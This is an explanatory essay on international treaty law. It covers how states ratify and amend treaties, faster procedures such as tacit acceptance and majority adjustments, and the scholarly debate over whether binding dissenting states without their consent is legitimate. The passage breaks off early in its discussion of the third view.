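# Treaties made in months and treaty rules that change without new ratification

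## How treaties bind states and how the process can be shortened

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. As a rule, it binds only the states that have accepted it, which usually takes two steps. A representative signs the text, and later the state ratifies it, formally taking on its obligations, often after its parliament has approved them. Changing a treaty normally requires the same steps again. The process can take years, but on a few occasions governments have found quicker ways. They agreed on two conventions on nuclear accidents within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, a meeting of the member states can tighten the limits on listed chemicals for every member without new ratification. Lawyers and political scientists disagree about whether such procedures are legitimate,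 because they save time by dropping part of what a state normally does to show its agreement.

Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, calls multilateral treaty-making slow and cumbersome, especially when it needs the approval of nearly two hundred nations. New treaties have also become rarer. Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014), in *When Structures Become Shackles*, counted between 34 and 37 new multilateral treaties reaching the UN Secretary-General in each decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, then 20 between 2000 and 2010, and none in 2011, 2012 or 2013. This decline is weak evidence against the procedure, because they attribute it partly to existing treaties already covering much of the ground and to governments coming to prefer informal arrangements.

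The general rules for treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The Convention itself took more than ten and a half years to enter into force, from 23 May 1969, when states concluded it, to 27 January 1980. It has 119 parties, but some of its rules restate customary law, which also applies to states outside it. Many of the rules are defaults that the drafters of a particular treaty can replace, and the ways of shortening the process depend on that freedom.

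### From negotiation to a binding treaty

Negotiation ends when the states adopt the text. The United Nations' *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* defines adoption as the formal act that settles the text's form and content. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, all the states that drew up the text must consent to its adoption. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority picks another rule. *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a United Nations drafting guide, describes the choice as one between consensus and a vote. A conference adopts a text by consensus when it takes no vote and no state present formally objects. Unanimity is stricter because every state must positively agree. A government that dislikes a text but does not formally object does not prevent consensus, and it has not promised to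 join the treaty.

Adoption by itself creates almost no obligations. Only the procedural clauses apply from that moment, such as those on how states may join and what the depositary does (Article 24(4)). The depositary is the official who keeps the treaty and tells the parties about signatures, ratifications and changes. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 550 multilateral treaties, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012).

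Under Articles 11 to 14 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can consent to be bound by signature, an exchange of documents, ratification, or any other means they agree on. Most multilateral treaties provide for signature subject to ratification. A state that signs on those terms does not yet have to carry out the treaty, but under Article 18 it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it will not join.

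Ratification takes up most of the time needed to bind states to a treaty. According to the United Nations' handbook, it allows a government to seek approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires before it has obligations to other states. There is generally no deadline. The word "ratify" is also used for two different acts. A parliament may "ratify" a treaty under the national constitution, but the treaty is not ratified internationally until the government deposits a signed instrument with the depositary. States that never signed can usually join in a single step, called accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

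A state that has ratified a treaty may still have to wait for other states before the treaty enters into force, meaning that it starts to bind. The drafters can set the conditions for this. If they set none, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the consent of every negotiating state. The 1967 protocol on the status of refugees needed six accessions and took effect on the day of the sixth. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty ratifications and then a further wait of at least sixty days. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by every state on an annexed list, so a single listed state that doesn't ratify can keep the treaty from binding anyone.

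A state is a party to a treaty if it has consented to be bound and the treaty is in force for it. Parties must perform the treaty in good faith. Every other state is a third state, and under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent.

### Making a treaty and changing one

This sequence creates two delays. The first is the time it takes to make a treaty, from the opening of talks to entry into force. The second is the time it takes to update a treaty that is in force but whose contents are out of date. A method that shortens one delay may not shorten the other, since a treaty that states conclude in five months can still take ten years to amend.

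Amendment is slow because the law treats an amendment much like a new treaty. Under Article 39, the rules on adoption, consent and entry into force that applied to the original treaty also apply to the amending agreement, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A party to the treaty that does not also become a party to the amending agreement is in much the same position as an outsider, and under Article 40(4) the amending agreement does not bind it.

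An amendment can leave two versions of a treaty in force at once. Parties that accept the amendment are bound by it in their dealings with each other, but the old text still governs their dealings with parties that did not accept it. Unless it says otherwise, a state that joins after the amendment has entered into force becomes a party to the amended treaty, and also to the unamended treaty in its dealings with parties that did not accept the amendment.

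Treaties often set their own threshold for amendments, which determines when an amendment takes effect but not which parties it binds. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, an amendment enters into force on the ninetieth day after three-fourths of the parties have deposited acceptances, and only for the parties that accepted it. If a treaty sets a proportion without fixing the date for counting, new parties can raise the number of acceptances needed, because the Secretary-General counts all current parties, including those that joined after the meeting adopted the amendment.

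### Five ways to save time

Some treaties let a state consent to be bound by signing "definitively", without a separate act of ratification. This is common in treaties between two states and rare in treaties among many, though some regional agreements allow it. A 1997 agreement on the technical inspection of vehicles, for example, lets a state either sign definitively or sign and then ratify. Definitive signature saves little time unless the threshold for entry into force is also low, since a treaty that needs sixty states will not be in force after three have signed definitively. The Chernobyl conventions allowed definitive signature and set a low threshold. A government that does not want the treaty, or must ask its parliament first, can still decline to sign definitively.

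Provisional application keeps the ratification step but lets states apply a treaty before completing it. Under Article 25, states may apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or they agree to it in some other way, such as an exchange of letters. The trade agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom, for example, was dated 30 December 2020 and applied provisionally from 1 January to 30 April 2021. States also use provisional application outside emergencies. In a collection of 59 treaties of the Economic Community of West African States, 48 provided for it.

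Both examples come from the *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) by the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law. The guide, which is not binding, gives urgency and building trust as typical reasons for provisional application. It also stresses that the practice is voluntary, that a state's internal law may limit it, and that it is not a way to bypass domestic procedures. The UN General Assembly (2021) took note of the guide and recommended it to the attention of states, which falls short of endorsing all of it. A state can decline provisional application at the outset. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, it can also stop later by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party, which is much easier than withdrawing from a treaty in force.

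Under tacit acceptance, a change takes effect after a set period unless enough states object. States don't have to accept it individually, because silence counts as acceptance. The effect of an objection varies by treaty. In one version described in the UN handbook, a single objection stops the change for every state. In the opt-out version, an objection exempts only the state that made it, and the change goes ahead for the others unless enough states object to block it. Any state can still refuse a change, but it has to notice it and act before the deadline. Governments have been wary of extending tacit acceptance from amendments to whole treaties. Helfer, citing a 1985 UN review, records that states objected loudly when the UN Secretariat suggested that certain new treaties might enter into force automatically, except for states that had voted against them or sent an opt-out notice.

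Some treaty rules can be changed by a majority decision with no opt-out, which binds even the parties that voted against it. A meeting of the parties to the Montreal Protocol can change its chemical limits this way, through decisions known as adjustments. Certain amendments to the rules of the International Monetary Fund also bind every member once three-fifths of the members, holding 85 percent of the voting power, have approved them. A state cannot exempt itself from such a change, but it can seek allies to block it for everyone. In the Fund, members holding a little over 15 percent of the votes between them can do this.

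Finally, states can let a small body make decisions that bind all members. The best-known examples are UN Security Council resolutions on peace and security. This method removes the general meeting and all the steps that would have followed it. Only states that sit on the body can block a decision, and only as far as its voting rules allow.

Helfer's phrase "nonconsensual international lawmaking" covers tacit acceptance, binding majority votes and decisions by a small body. He defines it as creating a legal obligation that binds a member of a treaty or organisation even if that state has not ratified or otherwise affirmatively accepted the obligation. (He also includes rulings of international courts that stretch a treaty beyond what its parties expected, but states do not use those to save time.) The label is contestable because a state that joined the treaty knew it contained the procedure.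 The state arguably gave advance consent, which means consenting once to a procedure and being taken to have accepted the rules later made under it.

### One limit, four procedures

The table uses an invented case to show the differences. A treaty with 100 parties lets each release 10 tonnes of a chemical a year, and new evidence shows that the cap must be halved. Eighty parties favour the change, twelve oppose it and eight have no view. The parties' meeting adopts the new cap of 5 tonnes on 1 March 2030, except in the last row, where a council of fifteen parties adopts it that day. The three-fourths threshold and the ninety days in the first row follow the Kyoto Protocol, and the other figures are made up.

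| Procedure | What has to happen next | New cap takes effect | Parties it binds | Total releases then allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment | Three-fourths of the parties deposit acceptances; the 75th arrives on 1 March 2033 | 30 May 2033 | 75 | 625 tonnes a year |
| Tacit acceptance with opt-out | Twelve months pass, during which 8 parties object | 1 March 2031 | 92 | 540 tonnes a year |
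| Majority decision, no opt-out | Six months pass after the depositary's notice, sent the same day | 1 September 2030 | 100 | 500 tonnes a year |
| Decision by a small body | Nothing; the council sets the date itself | 1 April 2030 | 100 | 500 tonnes a year |

Only the date in the first row could not have been known in advance. It depends on what happens in dozens of parliaments, and the threshold would have risen from 75 acceptances to 90 if twenty more states had joined the treaty in the meantime. The 25 parties that do not accept the 5-tonne cap can keep the 10-tonne cap for as long as they like. A party that accepted the new cap is bound by it toward the 74 others that accepted, but a party that did not accept can hold it only to 10 tonnes.

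Under tacit acceptance, the eight objectors are all among the twelve opponents. The other four opponents let the deadline pass, perhaps because they did not think the matter was worth a dispute or because a ministry had not dealt with the notice. On 1 March 2031, the new cap binds those four and the eight parties that had no view, although none of these twelve governments has taken any action.

Under the majority decision, all twelve opponents must comply from September 2030, and their only remaining way out is to withdraw from the treaty. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 allows a party to withdraw only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies that right, and the party must give at least twelve months' notice. An opponent that gave notice on the day of the vote would still be bound by the lower cap for six months. The council's decision is another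 five months faster, and 85 of the 100 parties had no vote on it.

The tonnages rest on the large assumption that every party keeps to its cap. Helfer calls it a participation deficit when states needed to solve a problem stay outside the rule, like the 25 in the first row, and a compliance deficit when states bound by a rule do not follow it. He worries that fixing the participation deficit may worsen compliance, because a government may find it easier to ignore an obligation it never accepted, but he argues that this trade-off is not inevitable. If the twelve opponents went on releasing 10 tonnes each, the majority decision would yield 560 tonnes, slightly worse than the version with an opt-out.

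Arguments about whether such procedures are acceptable draw on two standards. Input legitimacy depends on who took part in a decision and how, and output legitimacy depends on how well the decision solves the problem. Ordinary treaties do not necessarily have full input legitimacy. Pauwelyn and colleagues describe what traditional international law requires as "thin state consent", and suggest that the wider checks developing around informal cooperation, which cover participants, process and results, may be the better standard.

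## The view that each new obligation needs each state's acceptance

The oldest view is that a state owes only what it has accepted. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that the rules binding on states "emanate from their own free will". On this view, a change to a treaty needs the same acceptance as the treaty itself. Guzman (2011) criticizes the principle in *The Consent Problem in International Law* but still calls consent the foundation of international law. The view allows exceptions such as the bans on genocide and slavery, which bind every state whatever it has signed, so the dispute is over ordinary treaty rules.

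### What consent protects

If every state must accept a rule for itself, a refusal by a country of ten thousand people counts as much as one by a country of a billion. The legal philosopher Samantha Besson argues that this helps small and weak states resist domination by large ones. *The ethics of state consent to international law* (Pavel, 2025) responds to that argument and to the claim that governments are the best judges of which rules serve their citizens, so outsiders should not impose rules on them for their own good.

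Majority voting is a danger mainly because the same rule can cost some states far more than others. Ninety states with no chemical industry could vote for a ban that costs them nothing and costs the other ten a great deal. If each of the ten has to accept the ban separately, the ninety must offer them something or make a better case. Follesdal, in *The Significance of State Consent for the Legitimate Authority of Customary International Law*, counts protection against arbitrary decisions by others among the reasons to value consent. He adds that consent expresses the equal status of states, but this is a weaker reason to require each state's acceptance of every obligation. On his account, equal status does not require consent on any particular subject, provided that all states have it on the same subjects. A ballot with one vote for each state would seem to meet that condition, while a council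 with permanent members would not.

Consent also lets national institutions examine what they will have to carry out. Helfer grants this advantage, even though his article explores the case for doing without consent. A parliament can refuse a treaty before ratification, but after a binding vote abroad it can only decide how to comply. This argument carries little weight for authoritarian governments, because Follesdal thinks their claims to speak for their citizens are often plainly false, though he accepts that their populations may also need protection from other states.

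The last argument starts from the fact that no world police force makes states keep their treaties. A government that ratifies therefore stakes its reputation, and other governments can plan around its promise. Follesdal explains that this creates a duty because, by consenting, a state deliberately leads others to expect certain conduct, and they may give up options in reliance on it. He argues that disappointing an expectation one has created on purpose is a form of manipulation. An outvoted state has not created such an expectation about the new rule, at least not directly, and by voting no it warned everyone that it might not comply. But Follesdal also uses his principle to explain why some customary rules bind states that never formally agreed to them, so the principle does not make consent the only source of obligation. A state that accepts a voting clause may also lead others to expect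 that it will respect the result.

### Whether a state can accept a rule it has not seen

A state outvoted under a treaty's amendment clause has already accepted that clause. In his 1993 Hague Academy lectures, *Obligations Arising for States Without or Against Their Will*, the German international lawyer Christian Tomuschat considered whether this counts as consent to later amendments. In the passage that Helfer quotes, he says it would distort the picture to claim that states accept the substance of all future amendments when they accept a majority procedure. He calls such anticipatory consent "a pure legal fiction", something the law treats as true although it is not.

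Suppose a state joined a treaty in 2020, when the limit was 10 tonnes, and in 2030 voted against lowering it to 5. By joining, the state agreed to a way of making decisions, but its only decision about the 5-tonne limit was to oppose it, so it did not consent to that limit.

Tomuschat's point is about how to describe majority amendments and doesn't make them invalid, but their defenders do need some justification besides the dissenter's own agreement to the new rule. The point is also weaker against narrow powers than against wide ones. A state that lets a meeting choose a figure between 5 and 10 tonnes knows nearly everything the others can ask of it, while a state that lets them rewrite any article does not.

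Duncan Hollis, an American treaty lawyer, argued in 2005 that state consent still explained how treaties work, even though international organisations and other non-state bodies had come to take part in them. He reasoned that these bodies take part where states have agreed to let them. His argument is a good reason to keep consent in any description of treaty law, but it gives limited support for a veto over each new rule, because a voting clause also operates by states' agreement.

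### What governments told the United Nations

Governments had a chance to say how much each state's acceptance mattered to them in a UN review of treaty-making, which Australia, Egypt, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands and Sri Lanka proposed in 1977. The Secretary-General's report, included in the United Nations' *Analytical Review of the Process* (1985), noted growing concern about treaties that states ratified slowly or not at all. Governments were asked about the Secretariat's suggestion that some treaties might enter into force automatically for every state that did not object.

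*Post-Adoption Procedures*, a chapter of a United Nations volume published in 1985, contains replies that seventeen governments wrote in the early 1980s. Ten of them opposed automatic entry into force or raised legal objections to it. Spain and Qatar answered only "No," and Argentina did not want it for any category of treaty. The Soviet Union said that it would be illegal because it would violate state sovereignty and the principle of non-interference, and the Ukrainian Soviet republic said much the same. Cuba thought it pointless because states that had not ratified a treaty would still have no duty to comply, at least where national law required ratification.

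Several other objections were about national law. Mexico called the idea "undoubtedly unconstitutional, or at least illegal" for states whose legislatures take part in accepting treaties. Australia pointed to countries that must pass legislation before they can join a treaty. West Germany had similar concerns but would have allowed a simplified procedure on subjects that governments can handle without parliament. Italy called the proposal highly inadvisable but conceded that the ideas under discussion would make more sense if states adopted all treaties by broad and detailed consensus.

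Mali and the World Health Organization, however, supported the proposal. The Dutch government suggested its own version, in which a treaty would enter into force on a set date for every state at the negotiating conference except those that declared beforehand that they could not accept it. It considered the objection that some states might accept by silence and then not implement the treaty, and replied that this happens under the ordinary procedure too. The Council of Europe wanted active consent to remain the rule for treaties, but was willing to develop opt-outs for amendments that did not substantially change what states had to do.

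The seventeen governments are a small part of the UN's membership, and they were asked about whole treaties, a bigger step than updating a number in an existing one. The proposal would have let any state opt out by sending a notice, but most of those that addressed it still objected and wanted silence to count as refusal.

The review also partly supports their caution. Some treaties drew few ratifications because the texts, although adopted by the required majority, were not truly acceptable to many states. The UN's outer space committee worked only by consensus, and states seemed to accept its treaties faster. But the committee had produced only five, and no one could predict when its negotiations would end.

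However, a state may be slow to ratify a treaty it agrees with. The United States suggested that overworked ministries and a lack of trained staff explained part of the delay. According to the United Nations' *General Comments on the Review of the Multilateral Treaty-Making Process*, some developing countries said that shortages of money, technical capacity and personnel limited their part in treaty-making. This weakens the idea that a state which has not ratified has chosen not to. It is also a reason to be wary of opt-outs, because a ministry that lacks the staff to process a ratification may also lack the staff to object before a deadline.

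### The state that stays out

The main problem with this view is that a single state can leave everyone worse off by refusing to join. It may be holding out for better terms, or it may be free riding, benefiting from what the others achieve without contributing. Both produce Helfer's participation deficit.

An invented example shows the incentive to stay out of an agreement. Ten similar states each decide whether to cut their pollution. A cut costs the state that makes it 4 and brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten. If all ten cut, each receives 10 in benefits, for a net gain of 6. If one stays out, it gains 9 at no cost, while each of the others gains only 5. Each state therefore does better by staying out, but if all ten do so, each ends up with 0 instead of 6.

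The other states could pay the reluctant one to join. Joining would cost the tenth state 3, and its cut would be worth 9 to the other nine together, so they could pay it any sum between 3 and 9 and all ten would be better off. But each of the nine could then threaten to leave and demand the same. Such payments work better when the reluctant state is visibly different from the rest, for instance because it is much poorer.

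Another answer is to let willing states go ahead without the others. If five states cut together, each gains 1. None has a reason to leave if its departure would make the other four, who would then gain nothing, give up too. A sixth member would not stay, because it would gain 2 as a member but 5 if it left and the other five carried on. A treaty among five therefore holds, but its total gain is 30, compared with 60 if all ten states cut. Real treaties may do better if they attract latecomers. The Dutch government told the United Nations that a treaty often gains importance once it is in force and that other states then feel obliged to join.

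Defenders can also argue that a smaller treaty its members intend to follow is worth more than a universal one that many ignore. In the example, a vote that binds all ten states yields 60 only if the five unwilling states comply. If they don't, the result is still 30, and five states are in open breach. But states may intend to follow a rule because it requires little of them. Helfer cites the international lawyer Andrea Bianchi's observation that widely joined treaties tend to have fairly ineffective provisions because so many governments had to make concessions to one another.

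These replies are good enough where a group of states can achieve something worthwhile by itself, as with a shared river, but much less convincing where outsiders can undo the members' work. Helfer gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol, which he thought had little hope of slowing climate change unless all the major emitters joined.

### Whether refusal protects anyone

Pavel goes further and denies that an unlimited right to refuse protects the sovereignty of the state that has it. Every other state has the same right, so each is exposed to whatever the others refuse to stop doing. She draws on Immanuel Kant's account of people living without a government, who disagree about where one person's rights end and another's begin. The strong impose their own interpretation, and nobody can be sure that others will return their restraint. She argues that states without compulsory common rules are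 in a similar position. A border is secure only if the neighbours are bound to respect it, whether or not they want to.

One of Pavel's examples is a fishing dispute in the North Atlantic. Canada narrowed its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction two days before adopting a law that let it board Spanish and Portuguese vessels in international waters. Spain's freedom to refuse rules did not help it, because it needed a court that Canada could not avoid. Matt Lister, a philosopher who defends consent to international courts, would address such cases by delaying the effect of withdrawal from a court by six months to a year. Pavel replies that a government can plan its violation further ahead than that.

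She also doubts that requiring consent protects weak states in practice. Brazil, India and other countries faced threats of reduced access to the American market if they did not accept new trade rules on intellectual property. The United States threatened to withdraw aid from governments reluctant to sign agreements shielding its personnel from the International Criminal Court. The right to refuse protects a government less when refusing would do it serious harm. These cases do not show that a vote would have served such a government better, since a powerful state can put the same pressure on voters.

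Domestic statutes do not need each citizen's acceptance, and Besson notes that lawyers no longer treat consent as what makes domestic law valid or legitimate. But citizens who lose a vote usually have a constitution and courts to protect them. Pavel accepts that majority voting among states would reproduce existing inequalities of power unless states first had secure basic rights. This concern is close to Besson's worry about domination.

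She proposes revising the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties so that states keep individual consent for most subjects but decide by majority or supermajority on a list that includes climate change, shared resources such as the deep seabed, and the use of force. The Kantian argument fits rules about borders, force and courts best, because without them no state can tell what its sovereignty covers. It also applies to pollution limits to the extent that one state's emissions damage another's ability to look after its citizens. It does not show that a majority will choose the right limit.

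The new convention would at first bind only the states that signed it. It would bind the rest later, once enough states had joined for its rules to become customary law. The plan to limit consent therefore needs states' consent to begin, and the states that expect to be outvoted have the least reason to sign.

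## The view that agreeing to a procedure is enough

Pavel wants to change the general law of treaties. Defenders of a second view think this is unnecessary because a state can already consent to being outvoted. Joining a treaty is voluntary, and the text shows how its rules can change. On this view, a government that ratifies a treaty allowing two-thirds of the parties to tighten a limit has accepted any limit such a majority later sets. Similarly, someone who joins a club whose members set the yearly fee by vote owes the new fee even if she voted against it.

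This argument from advance consent assumes that consent to a method counts as consent to its results, which is more plausible for some methods than for others. It doesn't require the state to have foreseen each new rule, which Tomuschat thought impossible.

### Giving power away as a use of sovereignty

International delegation occurs when two or more states give an international body authority to make decisions or take actions. Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, argues that it is usually better understood as another way of using sovereign authority, because states consent to it and can nearly always take the authority back. She was answering American critics who treated delegation as a loss of sovereignty and feared that international bodies were taking power from national ones.

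Hathaway then turns to decisions that a state did not expect when it joined. One response is that governments knowingly enter a process that will change their obligations over time. They may want another body to make decisions for them to save effort, avoid blame at home or bind their successors. On this view, they intended the body to be free to make a decision even if they did not intend the decision itself. Helfer describes her as explaining this argument without necessarily endorsing it. He is right to be careful, because Hathaway goes on to say that when a body decides something wildly different from what states expected, their original consent is not an adequate answer by itself.

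Helfer himself raises two objections. Most treaties are not so openly designed to grow, and a state that endorsed the procedure may still ignore a rule it never accepted. The second objection is a prediction about behaviour and does not settle whether the state consented. A government can be bound by its consent and still be tempted to break the rule, as with any treaty its predecessors ratified.

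His classification also produces an odd result. The European Union required Eastern European countries to ratify certain treaties before they could join, and he counts those ratifications as consensual as long as each country followed its own approval procedure. But he counts a state that freely joined a treaty and then lost a vote under its rules as not having consented. If consent depends on formal steps, ratifying the voting clause should count too.

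Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, used data from the UN Treaty Series and found that almost half of all international agreements delegate some function. But the function they delegate most often is settling disputes, and a tribunal mostly applies rules that states have already accepted. Her figure is therefore weak evidence that states are used to being outvoted on new rules.

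### What conferences of the parties do

Much of the practice comes from environmental treaties, which usually have a conference of the parties. The International Law Commission defines this as a meeting of the parties to a treaty to review or implement it (quoted in Rioseco, 2023, *Conferences of the parties beyond international environmental law*). Fitzmaurice (2023), in a report for the Institut de Droit international, an association of international lawyers, writes that states created these conferences after the 1972 Stockholm conference on the environment to make managing treaties more efficient and flexible.

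Brunnée (2018), in *The Sources of International Environmental Law*, arranges environmental treaties' procedures for changing rules by how formal they are, citing her 2002 article *COPing with Consent*. Changes to a treaty's basic structure, such as its voting rules, and new commitments, such as emission cuts, tend to need formal consent by a specified majority of the parties. For technical or administrative updates to existing commitments, treaties typically count a party as consenting unless it opts out in time. At the informal end, conferences of the parties adopt decisions by consensus, and these decisions are not formally binding.

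The pattern supports a modest version of the argument. States have accepted silence as consent to changes that only update details, but have insisted on the most explicit consent to changes that would alter what they agreed to. These procedures generally let an objecting state escape or block the result, though the Montreal Protocol's adjustments are an exception because they allow no opt-out. Scott, in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law*, likewise argues that the innovations in environmental treaties test the limits of treaty law without departing significantly from consent, and then asks whether they should do so.

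Such procedures matter more as treaties age, because states have more old texts to update. By Brunnée's count, 9 of the 33 multilateral environmental agreements that states concluded from 1970 to 1972 were amendments, compared with 36 of the 57 from 2010 to 2012.

The informal decisions are a problem for the argument from advance consent. A government that let a conference issue non-binding decisions never agreed to be bound by them, yet Brunnée reports that the parties routinely carry out the detailed standards these decisions often contain. In her view, the authority of law depends on more than consent. A rule has authority if it grows out of shared understandings, is upheld in practice and meets certain standards of legality. She takes these standards from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, and they include being public, clear, possible to obey and reasonably constant. A decision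 that no parliament ratified could pass this test, but a limit that a conference changes every few months might fail it, because nobody could plan around it.

The International Law Commission has moved less far from consent. In *The International Law Commission and Community Interests*, Nolte (2017), then a member of the Commission, reports that it has insisted on the traditional rules centred on state consent, both for how treaties are interpreted and for how customary law forms.

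### How tightly the treaty draws the power

Suppose one treaty lets two-thirds of the parties change the yearly limit on a chemical, but only to a figure between 5 and 10 tonnes. The parties must first receive a scientific panel's report on the chemical's harm, and every party must have the proposal six months before the vote. A second treaty lets two-thirds of the parties amend any provision, including its statement of purpose.

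A state that releases 10 tonnes a year, and would pay 2 million dollars for each tonne it cut, can calculate before joining the first treaty that the worst possible vote, a 5-tonne limit, would cost it 10 million dollars a year. A parliament that approves the treaty knowing that figure has come close to approving the limit itself. Nobody can do this calculation for the second treaty, which might begin as an agreement on one chemical and end as a ban on an industry. The state's consent to the agreement on one chemical is no evidence that it would have accepted the ban.

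The scientific report lets the outvoted state argue that the evidence does not support the new figure, not only that the figure is against its interests. That argument is harder to make if the clause lets the parties act whenever they think it desirable. The criterion therefore has to be reasonably definite. The 1992 UN climate convention aims to avert dangerous climate change, but as Brunnée points out, states took twenty-three years to agree that this meant holding warming well below 2°C. They did so in a separate treaty, the Paris Agreement, which states could decline to join. If a vote could have fixed the meaning, a state that joined the convention in 1992 would have accepted the word "dangerous" without knowing whether it meant one degree of warming or three.

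Six months' notice gives a ministry time to consult its parliament and the affected firms, and to look for allies. A seat at the meeting matters for the same reason, although it may not give a state much influence. Hathaway observes that certain changes to World Trade Organization rules formally need every member's consensus, but the most powerful members often dominate the process and can leave others with changes they do not fully endorse.

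Safeguards such as notice and debate do not make up for a very wide power to amend. If a majority rewrites the treaty's purpose after a year's notice and a full debate, a state that objects has had a fair hearing, but it did not agree to the new purpose when it joined. If the majority can change only one number within a fixed range, the result stays close to what the state accepted, even when the vote is fairly hurried.

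A power can also grow without any vote. In Hathaway's main example, the European Court of Justice ruled that European Community law overrides national law and that individuals can rely on it in national courts. The political scientists Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell stress that the founding treaty contained neither principle and that member governments declared their opposition. Another political scientist, Andrew Moravcsik, disputes that the court escaped the control of the governments that created it, and describes European integration as a series of deliberate choices by national leaders. The members' decision to stay does not settle the matter because, as Hathaway allows, a state that remains in a treaty may approve of how it has developed or may just find leaving worse.

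### Whose consent it was

The argument treats the state as one person who agrees and is later held to the agreement. But governments change, and a rule adopted thirty years after ratification may bind a country whose political system has been replaced. Hathaway counted 261 entirely new constitutions among 187 states between 1960 and about 2007. Under international law, even a revolution does not release a state from its treaties. A dictatorship that joins a treaty with a voting clause therefore exposes a later democracy to rules that neither government chose.

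She does not think this defeats the argument, because promises would be useless if each new government could ignore them. Neighbours can leave a border lightly guarded only if they expect the border agreement to outlast the people who signed it. Domestic laws and constitutions also bind people who did not help make them. The border comparison fits a rule-changing procedure less well, because a border agreement fixes the line in advance, while a voting clause leaves future rules undecided. Hathaway suggests that states attach conditions to their consent. For example, the power to change rules could lapse every ten years unless each party renewed it, though this would bring back some of the delay that the procedure was meant to avoid.

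The people in a government who accept treaties may also differ from those who make its laws. In the United States, the Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds vote without the House of Representatives, so a president could use an international body to obtain a policy that Congress would not pass. Hathaway blames national rules for this and would fix it by making the procedures for approving treaties and passing laws more alike.

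Unequal power can also cast doubt on a state's consent. When American warships entered Tokyo Bay in the 1850s to make Japan open its ports, Japan's signature was not real consent, and the modern law of treaties would treat such an agreement as void. Hathaway contrasts this with Mexico, which by one disputed account joined the North American Free Trade Agreement only because the United States and Canada already had a trade agreement that would have left Mexico worse off if it stayed out. She argues that Mexico's consent still counted, because it had no right to stop its neighbours from dealing with each other. This is a reasonable test of whether a state was threatened, but it shows less about whether a weak state really accepted the voting clause, which may have been the part of the package it liked least and could not remove.

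### Leaving the treaty

Hathaway considers a state's power to take authority back even more important than its consent to give that authority. If a state can leave, other states' decisions control it only as long as it consents. Most treaties contain a withdrawal clause, though some allow withdrawal only after a fixed number of years or at set intervals. A few don't allow withdrawal, and the UN Charter has no clause on it.

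Withdrawal also usually takes time. The Paris Agreement requires one year's notice, and the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines requires six months. A state that is at war when those six months end stays bound by the mine treaty until the war is over. A notice period protects the other parties, but it can leave an outvoted state temporarily bound by the rule it is leaving to avoid, as in the earlier example of the chemical cap. Drafters could prevent this by exempting a withdrawing state from rules adopted shortly before or after its notice.

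A state still has some duties after it leaves a treaty. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, withdrawal does not cancel obligations that arose from carrying out the treaty while the state was a party, unless the parties agree otherwise. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in March 2019. Six years later, Philippine police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte on the Court's warrant, over killings that allegedly took place while the country was still a member. Under Article 43, a state that leaves also remains bound by any duty it has under customary law. The duty to prevent serious environmental harm to other states is one of these, and Brunnée describes it as very resilient. A country that left a pollution treaty would no longer be bound by the treaty's limit in tonnes, but it would still have to take care to prevent serious environmental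 harm to its neighbours.

The bigger difficulty is that leaving may do a state too much economic harm to be a realistic option. A member that quit the World Trade Organization when Hathaway wrote would have given up its guaranteed access to the markets of about 150 others. She notes that three-fourths of the members can decide that an amendment is important enough to put membership at stake. A member that has not accepted it may then withdraw, or stay only if the members' ministerial conference consents. A large economy may be able to refuse such an amendment, but a small exporter practically has to accept it.

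Some governments have recently left prominent treaties. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization, and both withdrawals took effect a year later. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia. These cases are evidence that states can leave treaties in practice. But they are poor evidence of what a small state would do if a majority imposed a limit it disliked. They involve a superpower and five states that believed their security was at stake, and none of the six left because it had lost a vote on a new rule.

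If every state could leave easily, the commitment might be worth little. Suppose the ten polluting states in the earlier example each gain 6 a year while they all cooperate. A state that could quit overnight would gain 9 in the first year, before the others reacted. If it had to give a year's notice, the others could plan to stop cutting pollution on the day it left. It would then gain 6 during the notice year and nothing afterwards, so it would have no reason to leave.

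This works only if the departing state believes that the others would stop. Each of the other nine still gains 5 a year by continuing without it, so it may expect them to continue, and a notice period then only delays its free riding. The parties would need some other penalty to keep it in, such as the loss of trade or aid, and the same penalty would fall on a state that wanted to leave because the majority had abused its power. Hathaway accepts this, saying that withdrawal must be possible but can carry a penalty. Giving the majority a narrow power reduces this conflict, because a state that knows the worst a vote can do to it has less need of an easy way out.

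## The view that good results can justify binding dissenters

A third view gives less weight to a state's consent and more to the harm its refusal does to everyone else. Defenders of this view argue that the objections of a few governments are a poor reason to go without a rule that would clearly leave the world better off. This is an appeal to output legitimacy. Guzman (2012) makes the general argument in *The Case Against Consent in International Law*. Helfer asks the narrower question of when states will obey a rule that others imposed on them.

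### What a requirement of consent blocks

An agreement can change both the total benefit to states and how they share it. Some agreements raise the total and leave every member better off. Guzman's example is the Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, which spared senders from buying stamps for each country a letter crossed. Nearly every state has joined. Requiring consent does no harm in such cases because no state has a reason to refuse.

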